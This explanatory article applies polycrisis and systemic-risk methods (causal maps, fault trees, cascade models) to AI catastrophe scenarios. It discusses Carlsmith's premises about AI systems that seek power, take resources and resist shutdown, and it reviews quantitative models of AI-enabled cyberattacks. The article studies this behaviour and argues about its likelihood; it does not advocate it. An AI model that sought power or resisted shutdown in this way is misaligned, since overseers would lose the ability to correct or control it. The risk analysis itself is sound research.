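# Using systemic and cascading risk methods from polycrisis research to analyse AI catastrophe scenarios

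## What polycrisis research studies and why it has been applied to AI

Polycrisis research studies how crises in different global systems, such as the economy, the climate, the food supply and public health, cause and worsen one another. For example, a war can raise grain prices, leading to protests over the price of bread in distant countries. If those protests bring down governments, foreign lenders may be left with unpaid debts. Someone who studies only the war or only the debts will misjudge both. Researchers therefore draw causal maps, ask experts which risks tend to lead to which others, write mathematical models of cascades (sequences in which one failure causes further failures) and simulate several catastrophes together.

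Some AI risk researchers have begun to borrow these ideas. The usual method in their field follows a single chain of events from a powerful AI system to a disaster, and they suspect this leaves out harm that AI could cause in combination with other problems.

### The history of the word

The French complexity theorist Edgar Morin and his co-author Anne Brigitte Kern introduced "polycrise" in 1993, as a subheading in their book *Terre-Patrie*. In the 1999 English translation, which Raj Patel quotes in *Polycrisis* (2026), they saw "no single vital problem, but many vital problems", and called the tangle of these problems the most vital one of all. Patel explains in *Where the danger lies* that their term *inter-rétro-actions* refers to loops in which each disaster makes the others worse. He traces the idea to the ecological movements after 1968 rather than to the fall of the Soviet Union.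 The dates favour that reading, since Mesnil Duprat's *From Crisology to Polycrisis* (2026) starts the genealogy with an essay Morin wrote in 1976.

The word "polycrisis" was rare for two decades before Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, brought it into political use in 2016. In an address to Greek employers that June, *Speech by Jean-Claude Juncker at the Annual General Assembly of SEV*, he listed security threats, the refugee crisis and the British referendum on EU membership, and said that these challenges had arrived together and "feed each other".

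In his newspaper column *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2022) gave English readers a concrete example. A bond market panic had just brought down a British government. The market was already nervous because the state faced an enormous bill for energy subsidies while the Bank of England was preparing to reduce the bond holdings it had built up during the Covid-19 pandemic. Energy problems and the pandemic had therefore both contributed to the government's fall. Tooze argued that such shocks interact to produce a joint effect "even more overwhelming than the sum of the parts", and that it is no longer plausible to point to a single cause or a single cure.

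Three months later, "polycrisis" was perhaps the most ubiquitous buzzword at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, according to TIME (2023), which also reported the historian Niall Ferguson's retort that it was "just history happening". The Forum defined a polycrisis as "a cluster of related global risks with compounding effects", whose total impact exceeds the sum of its parts (quoted in Torkington, 2023, *We're on the brink of a 'polycrisis'*). Mesnil Duprat counts fewer than 100 Google Scholar mentions of the term in 2020 and more than 7,600 in 2025. In Mesnil Duprat's academic sample, the share of texts citing Morin fell from 100% for 1993 to 2006 to 6% for 2022 to 2024.

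### What separates a polycrisis from bad luck

Mark, Holder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding polycrisis* that the word became popular but remained imprecise. They look most closely at the 2024 definition by Michael Lawrence and co-authors, a group around the Cascade Institute in Canada. It defines a global polycrisis as "the causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that seriously damages humanity's prospects.

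The important word is "causal". Suppose an earthquake strikes Chile in the same week that a German bank fails. Alone, the earthquake would have cost 10 billion dollars and the bank failure 20 billion. If the two together cost 30 billion, their timing was just bad luck. Now suppose the bank was financing the firms that repair Chilean ports, so repairs stall, trade stops, and the total cost rises to 45 billion. Polycrisis researchers try to explain the extra 15 billion, which exists only because the bank failure made the earthquake's effects worse. The Forum's wording is looser, since risks can be "related" without any of them causing another.

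The 10 billion and 20 billion figures are estimates of the harm each crisis would have caused without the other. An analyst who sets them too low will find entanglement between any two crises that happen in the same year. This problem is worse for an AI catastrophe, where even the combined harm is a guess.

Researchers also disagree about when a crisis begins. Lawrence's group says it begins once slow stresses have weakened a system, a fast trigger has pushed it out of its normal range, and people are suffering as a result. Mark and colleagues say it begins earlier, when risk is high and rising and someone has to decide quickly. By their definition, the Cuban Missile Crisis was a crisis even though no nuclear exchange followed. A period of fast AI development without an AI catastrophe could therefore count as a crisis by their definition, but not by that of Lawrence's group.

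### Systemic risk and global catastrophic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that a disruption in one part of a system spreads until the whole system breaks down. In the standard example, one bank defaults, its creditors cannot pay their own debts, and lending stops everywhere. *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk* (Liu and Renn, 2025), a review of both literatures, shows that the two ideas overlap, because systemic risk research also covers interacting risks to things as large as the energy supply or the stability of the climate. In Lawrence's usage, though, systemic risk is a possibility and a polycrisis is an event, so a fragile banking sector in a year without a crisis carries high systemic risk but is not a polycrisis. A systemic risk may also stay inside one system, whereas a polycrisis always involves several.

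Global catastrophic risk is the risk of loss of life and well-being on a global scale. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of 10% or more of humanity, which today means over 800 million people. The definition depends on the size of the loss, not its cause, so a large asteroid could meet it with no crisis beforehand. The financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 combined with food price rises and political unrest, which makes it a fair candidate for a polycrisis, but it came nowhere near the threshold. Existential risk, a term more common in writing on AI, covers human extinction and any decline from which humanity's potential could not recover.

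In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its damage. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, a 1% chance that a language model gives wrong medical advice is multiplied by an average liability claim of $500,000, giving an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. Two analysts can therefore agree that interaction between crises "raises the risk" while one means that catastrophe becomes more likely and the other that it becomes worse.

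"Systemic risk" has a different meaning in European Union law. The EU's AI Act regulates, among other things, general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, point 65 defines systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on public health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". Under point 64, high-impact capabilities must at least match those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the leading models improve. Examples of systemic risks in the AI Act's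 *Recital 110* include major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and the spread of illegal or false content.

That definition does not depend on interaction between global systems. A single advanced model that could help one group cause one terrible accident might legally pose a systemic risk without any cascade. Thousands of simple trading programs that crashed a market together would be a clear example of systemic risk to an economist, but would fall outside Article 3 because none of them is an advanced general-purpose model.

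### Feedback, tipping points and dependence

Feedback occurs when a change in a system comes back to affect the same system. Self-reinforcing feedback, which systems researchers call "positive" whether or not its effects are desirable, amplifies the original change. For example, when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, a faint hum is amplified repeatedly and becomes a shriek within a second or two. Dampening feedback, called "negative", counteracts the change, as when a thermostat turns the heating off as a room warms and back on as it cools. Most real systems contain both kinds, and the outcome depends on which is stronger at the time. An analyst who maps only the self-reinforcing loops will therefore predict runaway change even when dampening feedback would prevent it.

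A tipping point is a threshold past which a small push produces a large change that keeps going by itself and is hard to reverse. For example, someone leaning back on the hind legs of a chair can come forward again until the chair passes its balance point. The chair then falls over, and a small push will not set it upright. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), coral reefs have passed their tipping point and may functionally collapse within a decade.

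Dependence is how much one event's probability changes once another event has happened. Suppose two flatmates are each late for work on 10% of days. If their reasons are unrelated, both are late on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of days. If they ride the same bus, there is perhaps an 80% chance that one is late when the other is, so both are late on 8% of days. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). The bus is a common cause, a single factor that makes several failures likely at once without any of them causing another.

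The shared bus makes the flatmates late on the same days more often, but neither is late more often overall. At least one of them is late on 12% of days, compared with 19% if their reasons for being late were unrelated. Similarly, if an analyst learns that two disasters have a common cause, and already had the right probability for each, they should expect more years with both disasters and more years with neither. Raising the probability that both happen without lowering the probability that only one happens overstates the total risk.

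### Why AI researchers took an interest

An AI threat model describes how an AI system could cause a particular harm, including what the system can do, who or what directs it, which steps lead to the damage, and which safeguards have to fail on the way. A single-pathway threat model arranges these steps in one chain, usually with a probability for each step that assumes the earlier ones have happened. The familiar chain for existential risk, as Kasirzadeh summarises it, begins with an AI that is far more capable than people and has different goals from theirs. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so the AI takes the resources, resists shutdown, and humanity loses in one abrupt event. For the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, a catastrophe is abrupt by definition: "a single decisive event rather than any combination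 of events".

Such a chain is useful because a critic can attack it link by link. But it treats AI as something that arrives from outside, and the state of the world at that point hardly matters. Kasirzadeh objects that smaller AI harms, usually classed as ethical issues, could weaken society until a modest shock causes collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways in which AI well short of human level could change the danger from other, familiar sources of existential risk, including by helping people deal with them.

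The machine-learning paper *Position* (2026) divides the ways AI interacts with the polycrisis into material pathways, such as energy use and resource extraction, and informational ones, such as faster decision cycles and the synchronizing of separate systems. If many banks or ministries rely on one AI model, for example, its mistakes affect all of them at the same time, and a threat model that follows only one institution's failure will leave out the others.

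Research of this kind is new. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge observes that specialists typically study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately, even though these dangers can affect one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) found no earlier study that covered all three of AI, systemic risk and interaction between AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

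Single-chain analysis can be fairly defended against these criticisms. Probability theory allows an analyst to add a link for a pandemic already under way, or to make a later link more probable because an earlier one weakened the government. Loops are harder to fit because a chain runs one way, but even a loop can be written out as a series of steps over time. A map with forty arrows and no numbers may also be harder to prove wrong than a chain with six links. It is still unsettled whether causal maps, expert networks, cascade models and combined simulations find AI dangers that a careful chain would miss, and how far these methods overstate those dangers when their users count one dependence twice or forget that people repair what breaks.

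## How single-pathway AI threat models work

If a catastrophe requires all n steps of a single-pathway threat model, its probability is

P = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

Each p is the probability of one step, given the steps before it. This formula, the chain rule of probability, is exact even when the steps influence one another. It gives a wrong answer only when someone enters wrong probabilities, for example by estimating a step without accounting for the earlier ones. Most arguments about the method concern how often people enter wrong probabilities.

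### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known AI example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked how likely it is that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems it can no longer control. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. He split his argument into premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

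| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
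| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He gave the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected smaller AI failures to come first and serve as warnings. After a frightening incident, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws. Carlsmith accounted for this dampening feedback by lowering the probabilities of the later steps.

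He did not put much trust in the result. When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the individual premises, so readers cannot tell which of them he had come to think more likely.

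Readers can also revise the estimate. Someone who now considers the first premise certain can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the product to about 8%. But this is right only if the other five figures stay the same. If powerful systems arrive early, researchers have less time to learn how to control them, so the figure for the third premise should probably rise as well.

### Fault trees

A chain describes one route to a harm. Engineers who need to cover several routes use a fault tree, which starts from the harm and works backwards to its possible causes. An "and" gate means all the causes below it must occur, while an "or" gate means any one is enough.

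Suppose a cellar floods if there is a heavy storm and the pump fails. The pump fails if the power goes out or the motor has seized. A heavy storm has a 20% chance of occurring in a given year. During one, there is a 10% chance of a power cut and a 5% chance that the motor has seized. If those two faults are independent, the pump keeps working with probability 90% × 95%, or 85.5%, so it fails with probability 14.5%. The chance of a flood is then 20% × 14.5%, or 2.9%. For any number of independent causes, the formula for an "or" gate is

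P = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × ... × (1 − pn)

The tree also helps the owner choose a safeguard. A backup battery would cut the risk of a flood to 1%, while a new motor would cut it only to 2%.

The 10% chance of a power cut applies during storms, and on an ordinary night it might be only 1%. An analyst who drew a tree could still use the 1% figure by mistake and put the risk of a flood at 1.2%. That is less than half the true value, because the storm that brings the water also makes a power cut more likely.

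AI researchers need both kinds of gate to model cyberattacks, for example. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an "or" gate for the first stage, since an intruder can get in by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. It applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. An analyst who gives one small probability to a stage with several alternative routes will understate the risk. But "and" gates can be reassuring, because even if AI greatly improves an attacker's knowledge, the overall chance of success may barely rise while the physical steps remain very hard.

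### Pathway models of 2025 and 2026

Recent threat models describe more specific harms than Carlsmith's argument does. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws flowcharts for six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each flowchart runs from a hazard to an event to its consequences. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model with hacking skills, the event is an attack, and one consequence is damage to critical infrastructure. Chin also marks where safeguards could go. For example, developers could limit the model's skills, or defenders could strengthen their networks and prepare to contain the damage.

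Chin assigns no probabilities and covers only one scenario for each risk. The format also suits some risks better than others. For geopolitical conflict, Chin lists an unstable international environment as the hazard and says any event could set off a war, so the flowchart gives a government little idea of what to prevent. Chin classes this risk and gradual loss of control as non-linear, meaning they involve feedback or interacting failures, and acknowledges that several risks could combine in a polycrisis. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also expect most real AI risks to have a mixture of causes.

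Other researchers have quantified their pathways. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they combined the number of attackers, how often each tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They split the attempt into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate the harm without AI.

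Murray and colleagues next estimated how much AI adds to the risk, using scores on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, as evidence of what a model can do. In a Delphi study of one scenario, nine security experts estimated how a model with a given score would change each factor, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. The team also had language models play the part of experts, which made it practical to cover all nine scenarios, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The team then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges and combined them to give a spread of possible annual losses instead of a single figure.

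In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm, and no single factor explained the increase. The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The simulated experts often predicted smaller effects than the humans did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The underlying difficulty, according to the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), is that there is little data on harm that can be traced directly to AI. Experts have to fill the gap with estimates, and nobody can yet check most of these against actual outcomes.

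Anterola and colleagues used a similar model to ask when an AI company should tighten its safeguards. They started with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To measure what AI could add, they used a test that requires an AI model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. No model released before 2026 had completed it.

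Researchers estimated that giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year in harm, around 73% of it from low-skill crime such as phishing. The estimate assumes that AI does not help defenders, although they can also use it to find flaws and filter messages. If defenders' AI cancelled half of the low-skill harm, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. Most of the other inputs are the researchers' guesses, so their only firm conclusion is that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. They gave no figure for biological attacks because they judged the evidence too thin.

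*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) quantifies the threat of biological misuse, but only for one phase of an attack. It treats each step in a language model's instructions as a trial that either succeeds or fails, then multiplies the chance of overall success by the expected casualties. The score could help compare two models, but it is much weaker evidence of how many attacks to expect.

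### What explicit steps make possible

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, could show exactly where he disagreed because Carlsmith's steps are explicit. Carlsmith had also written a three-premise version of his argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave the same premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

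Soares and Carlsmith differ most on the third premise, that badly aligned systems, once deployed, would take power from humanity. Soares expects society to waste any warning it gets, and points out that governments have not banned risky research on making viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith replies that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, provoked strong reactions. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how well societies correct mistakes, which people can study without knowing anything about AI.

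Explicit steps also help researchers see what evidence to look for. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, turns Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims and examines the evidence for them. Explicit steps also help policymakers choose safeguards. When every step is necessary, halving the probability of any one step halves the overall probability, so a government that cannot influence whether companies build powerful systems can concentrate on how they deploy them.

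### The dispute over multiplying many stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 2% chance of winning it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, considered this an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny answer. By the following March Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance (50% × 50%) of passing the remaining two, according to Arbital's version of the article.

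One surprising nomination does not prove that the 2% forecast was too low. Yudkowsky argues that a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the forecaster should expect the later stages to be easier. In a passage quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he says that forecasters have to assume a world in which every earlier stage succeeded.

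Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% has the same problem. People who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to choose probabilities near 50%, so an argument with n steps comes out near 1 in 2^n whatever its subject. Six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%. When Soares tested this on himself, his quick guesses gave 69% for Carlsmith's six premises and 77% for the three-premise version of the same argument. Carlsmith's own two versions agree, but he had tried to make them consistent, so their agreement is little evidence that 5% is right.

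As a made-up example, suppose a catastrophe happens only if three safeguards fail, and each has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail 12.5% of the time. Now suppose each safeguard's chance of failing depends only on whether the people in charge are competent. There is a 50% chance that they are incompetent, in which case each safeguard fails 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that they are competent, in which case each fails 10% of the time. Each safeguard still fails half the time overall, but all three fail together 36.5% of the time. The chain rule gives the same answer if the analyst enters 50%, 82% and 89%, since each failure makes it more likely that the people in charge are incompetent. An analyst who enters 50% three times understates the risk almost threefold.

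Carlsmith had already listed this danger in his report. In his replies to Soares, he defends chains because some predictions do require many separate things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, multiplying small probabilities is the right response. A very short argument can also hide steps that the conclusion needs. When one factor affects several premises, Carlsmith recommends making it a premise itself. In Trump's case, that factor could be his skill as a campaigner.

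Carlsmith's remedy would work for the safeguards example, with competence as the first step. Anterola and colleagues do something similar for biological attacks. They estimate each stage separately for attackers of different skill levels, because a team that gets through one difficult stage is more likely to get through the next. Their cyberattack model leaves out such links. Carlsmith's six premises do not include a shared factor either, so it is hard to know how much dependence his figures already reflect. He doubts that the real dependence is strong, since the difficulty of aligning an AI has little to do with how well governments respond to accidents. If he is right, Soares's objection matters less than the safeguards example suggests.

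### Many routes to catastrophe

Soares also thinks Carlsmith built the chain for the wrong outcome. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) argues that survival, rather than catastrophe, needs many things to go right. Governments must not get in the way, researchers must solve the technical problems in time, and the first organisation to build a very powerful system must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one. If any of these fails, the result may be disaster, so catastrophe sits under an "or" gate. He puts the probability of catastrophe in our lifetimes above 90%.

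His earlier comments on Carlsmith show how much this choice matters. If survival has three requirements, and someone trying to be cautious gives them probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5% and the chance of catastrophe is 77.5%. Similarly, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland says he thinks people estimate the risk too low when they ask how to avoid a catastrophe instead of how to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

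But a chain of requirements for survival can mislead in the same way as a chain of steps to catastrophe. Carlsmith objects that humanity might survive without meeting all three requirements, for instance if mediocre researchers faced an easy technical problem. Soares accepts that his requirements depend on one another, since a society able to meet one is more likely to meet the rest. The chance of survival is therefore, he agrees, higher than the product of the separate probabilities. He remains pessimistic because he thinks governments and companies are generally incompetent, citing the American response to Covid-19. A commenter on his post, titotal, pointed out that the list never states a crucial premise, that an early AI system that turned against humanity would almost certainly win.

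*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that long lists of routes to disaster can also inflate an estimate. Small overestimates add up when any one route is enough, just as small underestimates compound when every step in a chain must occur. Suppose an analyst lists ten independent routes and cautiously gives each a 10% chance. The chance that at least one leads to disaster is then 65%. If the right figure for each route was 3%, the result should have been 26%.

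Carlsmith calls his result a lower bound because his chain leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a company might deploy one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and he doubts that they account for more than half of the risk. His estimate also excludes catastrophes that do not involve AI systems seeking power, such as those in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

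An analysis that covers only one route to catastrophe can also recommend a safeguard that makes another route more dangerous. The blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting advanced models to governments and trusted organisations, which could prevent misuse but also concentrate power in a few hands.

One pathway can also lead to another. Anterola and colleagues point out that criminals can use stolen passwords to begin a ransomware attack, in which they lock a company's files and demand payment. Their model treats the pathways as separate and adds up the harm, so it may count some damage twice. They suggest that a more mature version should use an attack tree (a fault tree for deliberate attacks) or a causal graph that shows how one crime leads to another.

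## Mapping stresses, triggers and crises

A causal map uses arrows, which can branch, merge and form loops, to connect causes to their effects. *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024) explains how the Cascade Institute makes its maps. Unlike Carlsmith's six premises, these maps have no probabilities, so their conclusions depend on which elements and arrows the analyst includes.

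### Building a map

The analyst first chooses which systems to map. A system is a set of parts that depend on one another closely enough to behave as a whole, such as the global food supply or the global economy.

The next step is to map the stresses, the slow processes that weaken each system over years or decades. Some are pressures that build up, like a population's anger at its government. Others are contradictions, where a system undermines itself, as when an unregulated market produces pollution that later damages the economy. A system can also become vulnerable as it grows more complex, for example when every bank owes money to every other bank.

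The analyst then looks for triggers, which take between seconds and weeks. If lightning starts a forest fire after months of drought, the drought is the stress and the lightning is the trigger. Finally, the analyst marks the crises, where a system has left its normal range, and draws the arrows. Lawrence and colleagues advise against showing more than 12 elements at once and warn that the first draft is "almost always a mess".

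The analyst reads the finished map by counting arrows. Elements with many outgoing arrows are influential and may be good places to intervene, while those with many incoming arrows are vulnerable.

The 2008 financial crisis shows how these elements fit together within one system. For years, banks had traded complicated securities whose value depended on overpriced houses. They also held so many of the same securities that losses at one bank threatened the rest. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers then triggered a cascade of defaults. The crisis ended after central banks rescued large commercial banks, cut interest rates sharply and lent enormous sums. The world economy settled into a new state of weak demand and very low interest rates, which lasted until the Covid-19 pandemic.

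Researchers picture such a system as a ball in a valley. Everyday shocks push the ball around, and the slopes bring it back. Stresses make the valley shallower, until a shock that once did little can push the ball out. The ball may then return or settle in a different valley, as the world economy did after 2008. Without central banks on a map of that crisis, an analyst could not explain why the defaults stopped.

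### How crises reach other systems

Crises in different systems can become entangled by three routes, which Lawrence's group borrowed from research on abrupt changes in ecosystems. The first is a common stress, a slow process that weakens several systems at once. The second is a domino effect, in which a crisis in one system pushes another towards a crisis of its own. The third is feedback between systems, in which crises affect one another in a loop. The group also describes six narrower forms of interaction, which an analyst can combine to map any of these routes.

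| Form of interaction | Example |
|---|---|
| One stress weakens several systems | An ageing population strains hospitals and shrinks the workforce |
| One trigger sets off crises in several systems | Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused crises in both energy and food |
| Stresses in two systems worsen each other | Families who spend most of their income on food cannot pay for education, so they stay poor and struggle to buy food |
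| A stress in one system produces a trigger in another | A warming climate drives animals into new areas, where one of their viruses infects people |
| A crisis in one system adds a stress or trigger to another | Covid-19 deepened inequality, and government spending in response triggered inflation |
| Two crises change each other | War takes money away from climate action, while climate damage causes conflict over resources |

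A stress or trigger that affects several systems is a common cause, and it needs a different remedy from a domino effect. Suppose two banks fail in the same week. If the second failed because the first owed it money, a limit on lending between banks would have helped. If both failed because they relied on the same faulty AI model to approve loans, that limit would have done nothing, and regulators should have encouraged banks to use different models.

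### Domino diagrams and causal loops

A domino diagram is a timeline that runs from left to right. In one example by Lawrence and colleagues, growing contact between people and animals allows a virus to infect humans, and fast global transport helps it cause a pandemic. The pandemic disrupts supply chains, and this disruption, the war in Ukraine and shortages of basic goods all contribute to global inflation. Further right, the arrows lead to possible bank failures, poor harvests, famine and civil violence. These later arrows are forecasts, so they deserve less confidence than the earlier ones.

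Causes cannot come after their effects, so a domino diagram cannot show loops. The institute uses a version of the causal loop diagram for those. In its main example, economic turmoil helps nationalist leaders win power. They cut trade and international cooperation, which deepens the turmoil. Less cooperation also slows action on climate change, so extreme weather drives more people to migrate, and hostility to migrants strengthens the nationalists.

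In a full causal loop diagram, every arrow has a sign. A plus means that more of the cause produces more of the effect, and a minus means that it produces less. Multiplying the signs around a loop shows whether the feedback is self-reinforcing (plus) or dampening (minus). For example, more rabbits lead to more foxes (plus), and more foxes lead to fewer rabbits (minus), so the product is a minus and the feedback is dampening. A single wrong sign therefore makes a dampening loop look self-reinforcing, or the reverse.

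The example loops that Lawrence and colleagues draw are all self-reinforcing, although they say that more advanced diagrams should include dampening loops as well.

### AI on the Cascade Institute's maps

*Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) identifies 14 stresses that weaken nine global systems. One is the spread of AI. The paper traces this stress to infrastructure, where people are handing control of hospitals, power grids and supply chains to programs that nobody fully understands. From there, AI affects five more systems. It displaces workers, fuels an arms race between great powers, and makes it easier for governments to watch their citizens and for others to mislead them. Its data centres need large amounts of electricity and may compete with farms for water.

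Besides AI, only three stresses, including climate heating, affect as many as six systems. The three researchers caution that this number measures how widely a stress spreads, not how severe it is. The number also depends on how they divide the world into systems. If they merged climate and ecology, which they count separately, climate heating and the other two stresses would each affect five systems, and only AI would still affect six.

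Health is not among the six systems. The researchers mention that AI could help bioterrorists, but they list this danger under world order. Their diagram therefore has no line from AI to health, although several single-pathway models of AI catastrophe focus on biological attacks.

Collins (2026), in *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions*, looks more closely at one industry. Canadian banks and insurers depend on AI in their daily work, mostly through a few American cloud companies, and they also invest in the AI industry. To show how such risks combine, Collins describes a scenario in six steps:

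1. A severe drought in a region with many data centres reduces the water available for cooling, while air conditioning strains the power grid.
2. Data centres have to cut back, and customers start to doubt that cloud services are reliable.
3. Financial firms that depend on AI have problems with their services.
4. Public anger about the industry's use of water and power leads to new restrictions.
5. Investors expect less growth from data centres, and share prices in the sector fall.
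6. The losses spread to everyone who holds the same shares or funds that track the market.

Both the service problems and the political reaction start with the drought, and both could worry investors. A map shows these links more clearly than a single chain would. Collins calls the scenario plausible but does not estimate its probability. None of the scenario's steps includes a response that would limit the damage, such as operators moving some work to data centres in wetter regions.

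Canada's banking regulator shares part of this concern. In October 2026 it focused on how the most advanced AI can amplify cyber, technology, third-party and reputational risks, according to The Canadian Press' *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026). This supports drawing arrows from AI to each of these risks, but not the later arrows in Collins's scenario, which run from worried investors to losses across the market.

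The Cascade Institute focuses on stresses because nobody can predict when and where most triggers will occur. This reasoning applies less well to AI than to triggers such as lightning, because a company decides when to release a model and can test it first. In April 2026, as Collins recounts, Anthropic delayed the public release of its Mythos model because the model had found thousands of security flaws in widely used software. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve then met the heads of large banks to make sure they were protecting their systems. An analyst who tracked only the slow spread of AI would miss decisions like these, which can stop a trigger from occurring.

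### A map of the data-centre boom

The data centre boom is a good test of the method because AI companies are borrowing heavily to fund it. Collins reports that in spring 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure that year. He quotes a report by the bank RBC that investment by big technology companies had more than doubled in two years, to $427 billion in 2025. He also cites an estimate that building AI infrastructure could cost $3 trillion to $5 trillion in the coming years, with a significant part coming from global debt markets.

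Collins quotes the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, as saying that firms increasingly pay for AI with bonds, leases and loans. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks, is an especially fast-growing source of this funding.

On a map of the boom, the stresses are this borrowing and the stock market's dependence on a few technology companies. The trigger might be a disappointing earnings report. The possible crises are a crash in share prices, a wave of loan defaults and a general credit shortage. In the table, "documented" means people have observed the link at least once, and "conjectured" means it is only a reasonable guess.

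| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending grows, so companies borrow more | Documented | The Bank for International Settlements observes that firms increasingly turn to outside finance as their need for AI investment grows |
| Companies borrow more, so private credit funds hold more AI debt | Documented | The Bank for International Settlements describes this source as growing fast |
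| One large AI company disappoints investors, and the whole market falls | Documented on a small scale | Nvidia's shares fell after its results in February 2026 and pulled the index down; seven technology companies make up over 30% of the S&P 500 |
| An attack on data centres disrupts banking | Documented | Iranian drones struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, disrupting banking and payments |
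| A power shortage at data centres disrupts banking | Conjectured | Backup generators last for hours, but a major grid failure could last for weeks |
| Data-centre construction takes money and workers from factories | Conjectured | US spending on factory construction fell 2.5% while spending on data centres rose almost 18%, but other causes could explain the fall |
| AI revenue disappoints, and data-centre owners default on their loans | Conjectured | Many AI products have yet to prove that they can earn enough |
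| Defaults make lenders refuse credit to other firms | Conjectured | The governor of the Bank of Canada worries about how private credit will behave under stress |
| AI share prices fall, companies buy fewer chips, and chipmakers' shares fall further | Conjectured, self-reinforcing | Some AI companies invest in the firms that buy their hardware |
| AI share prices fall, companies cancel projects and need fewer loans | Conjectured, dampening | Companies can postpone buildings they have not started |

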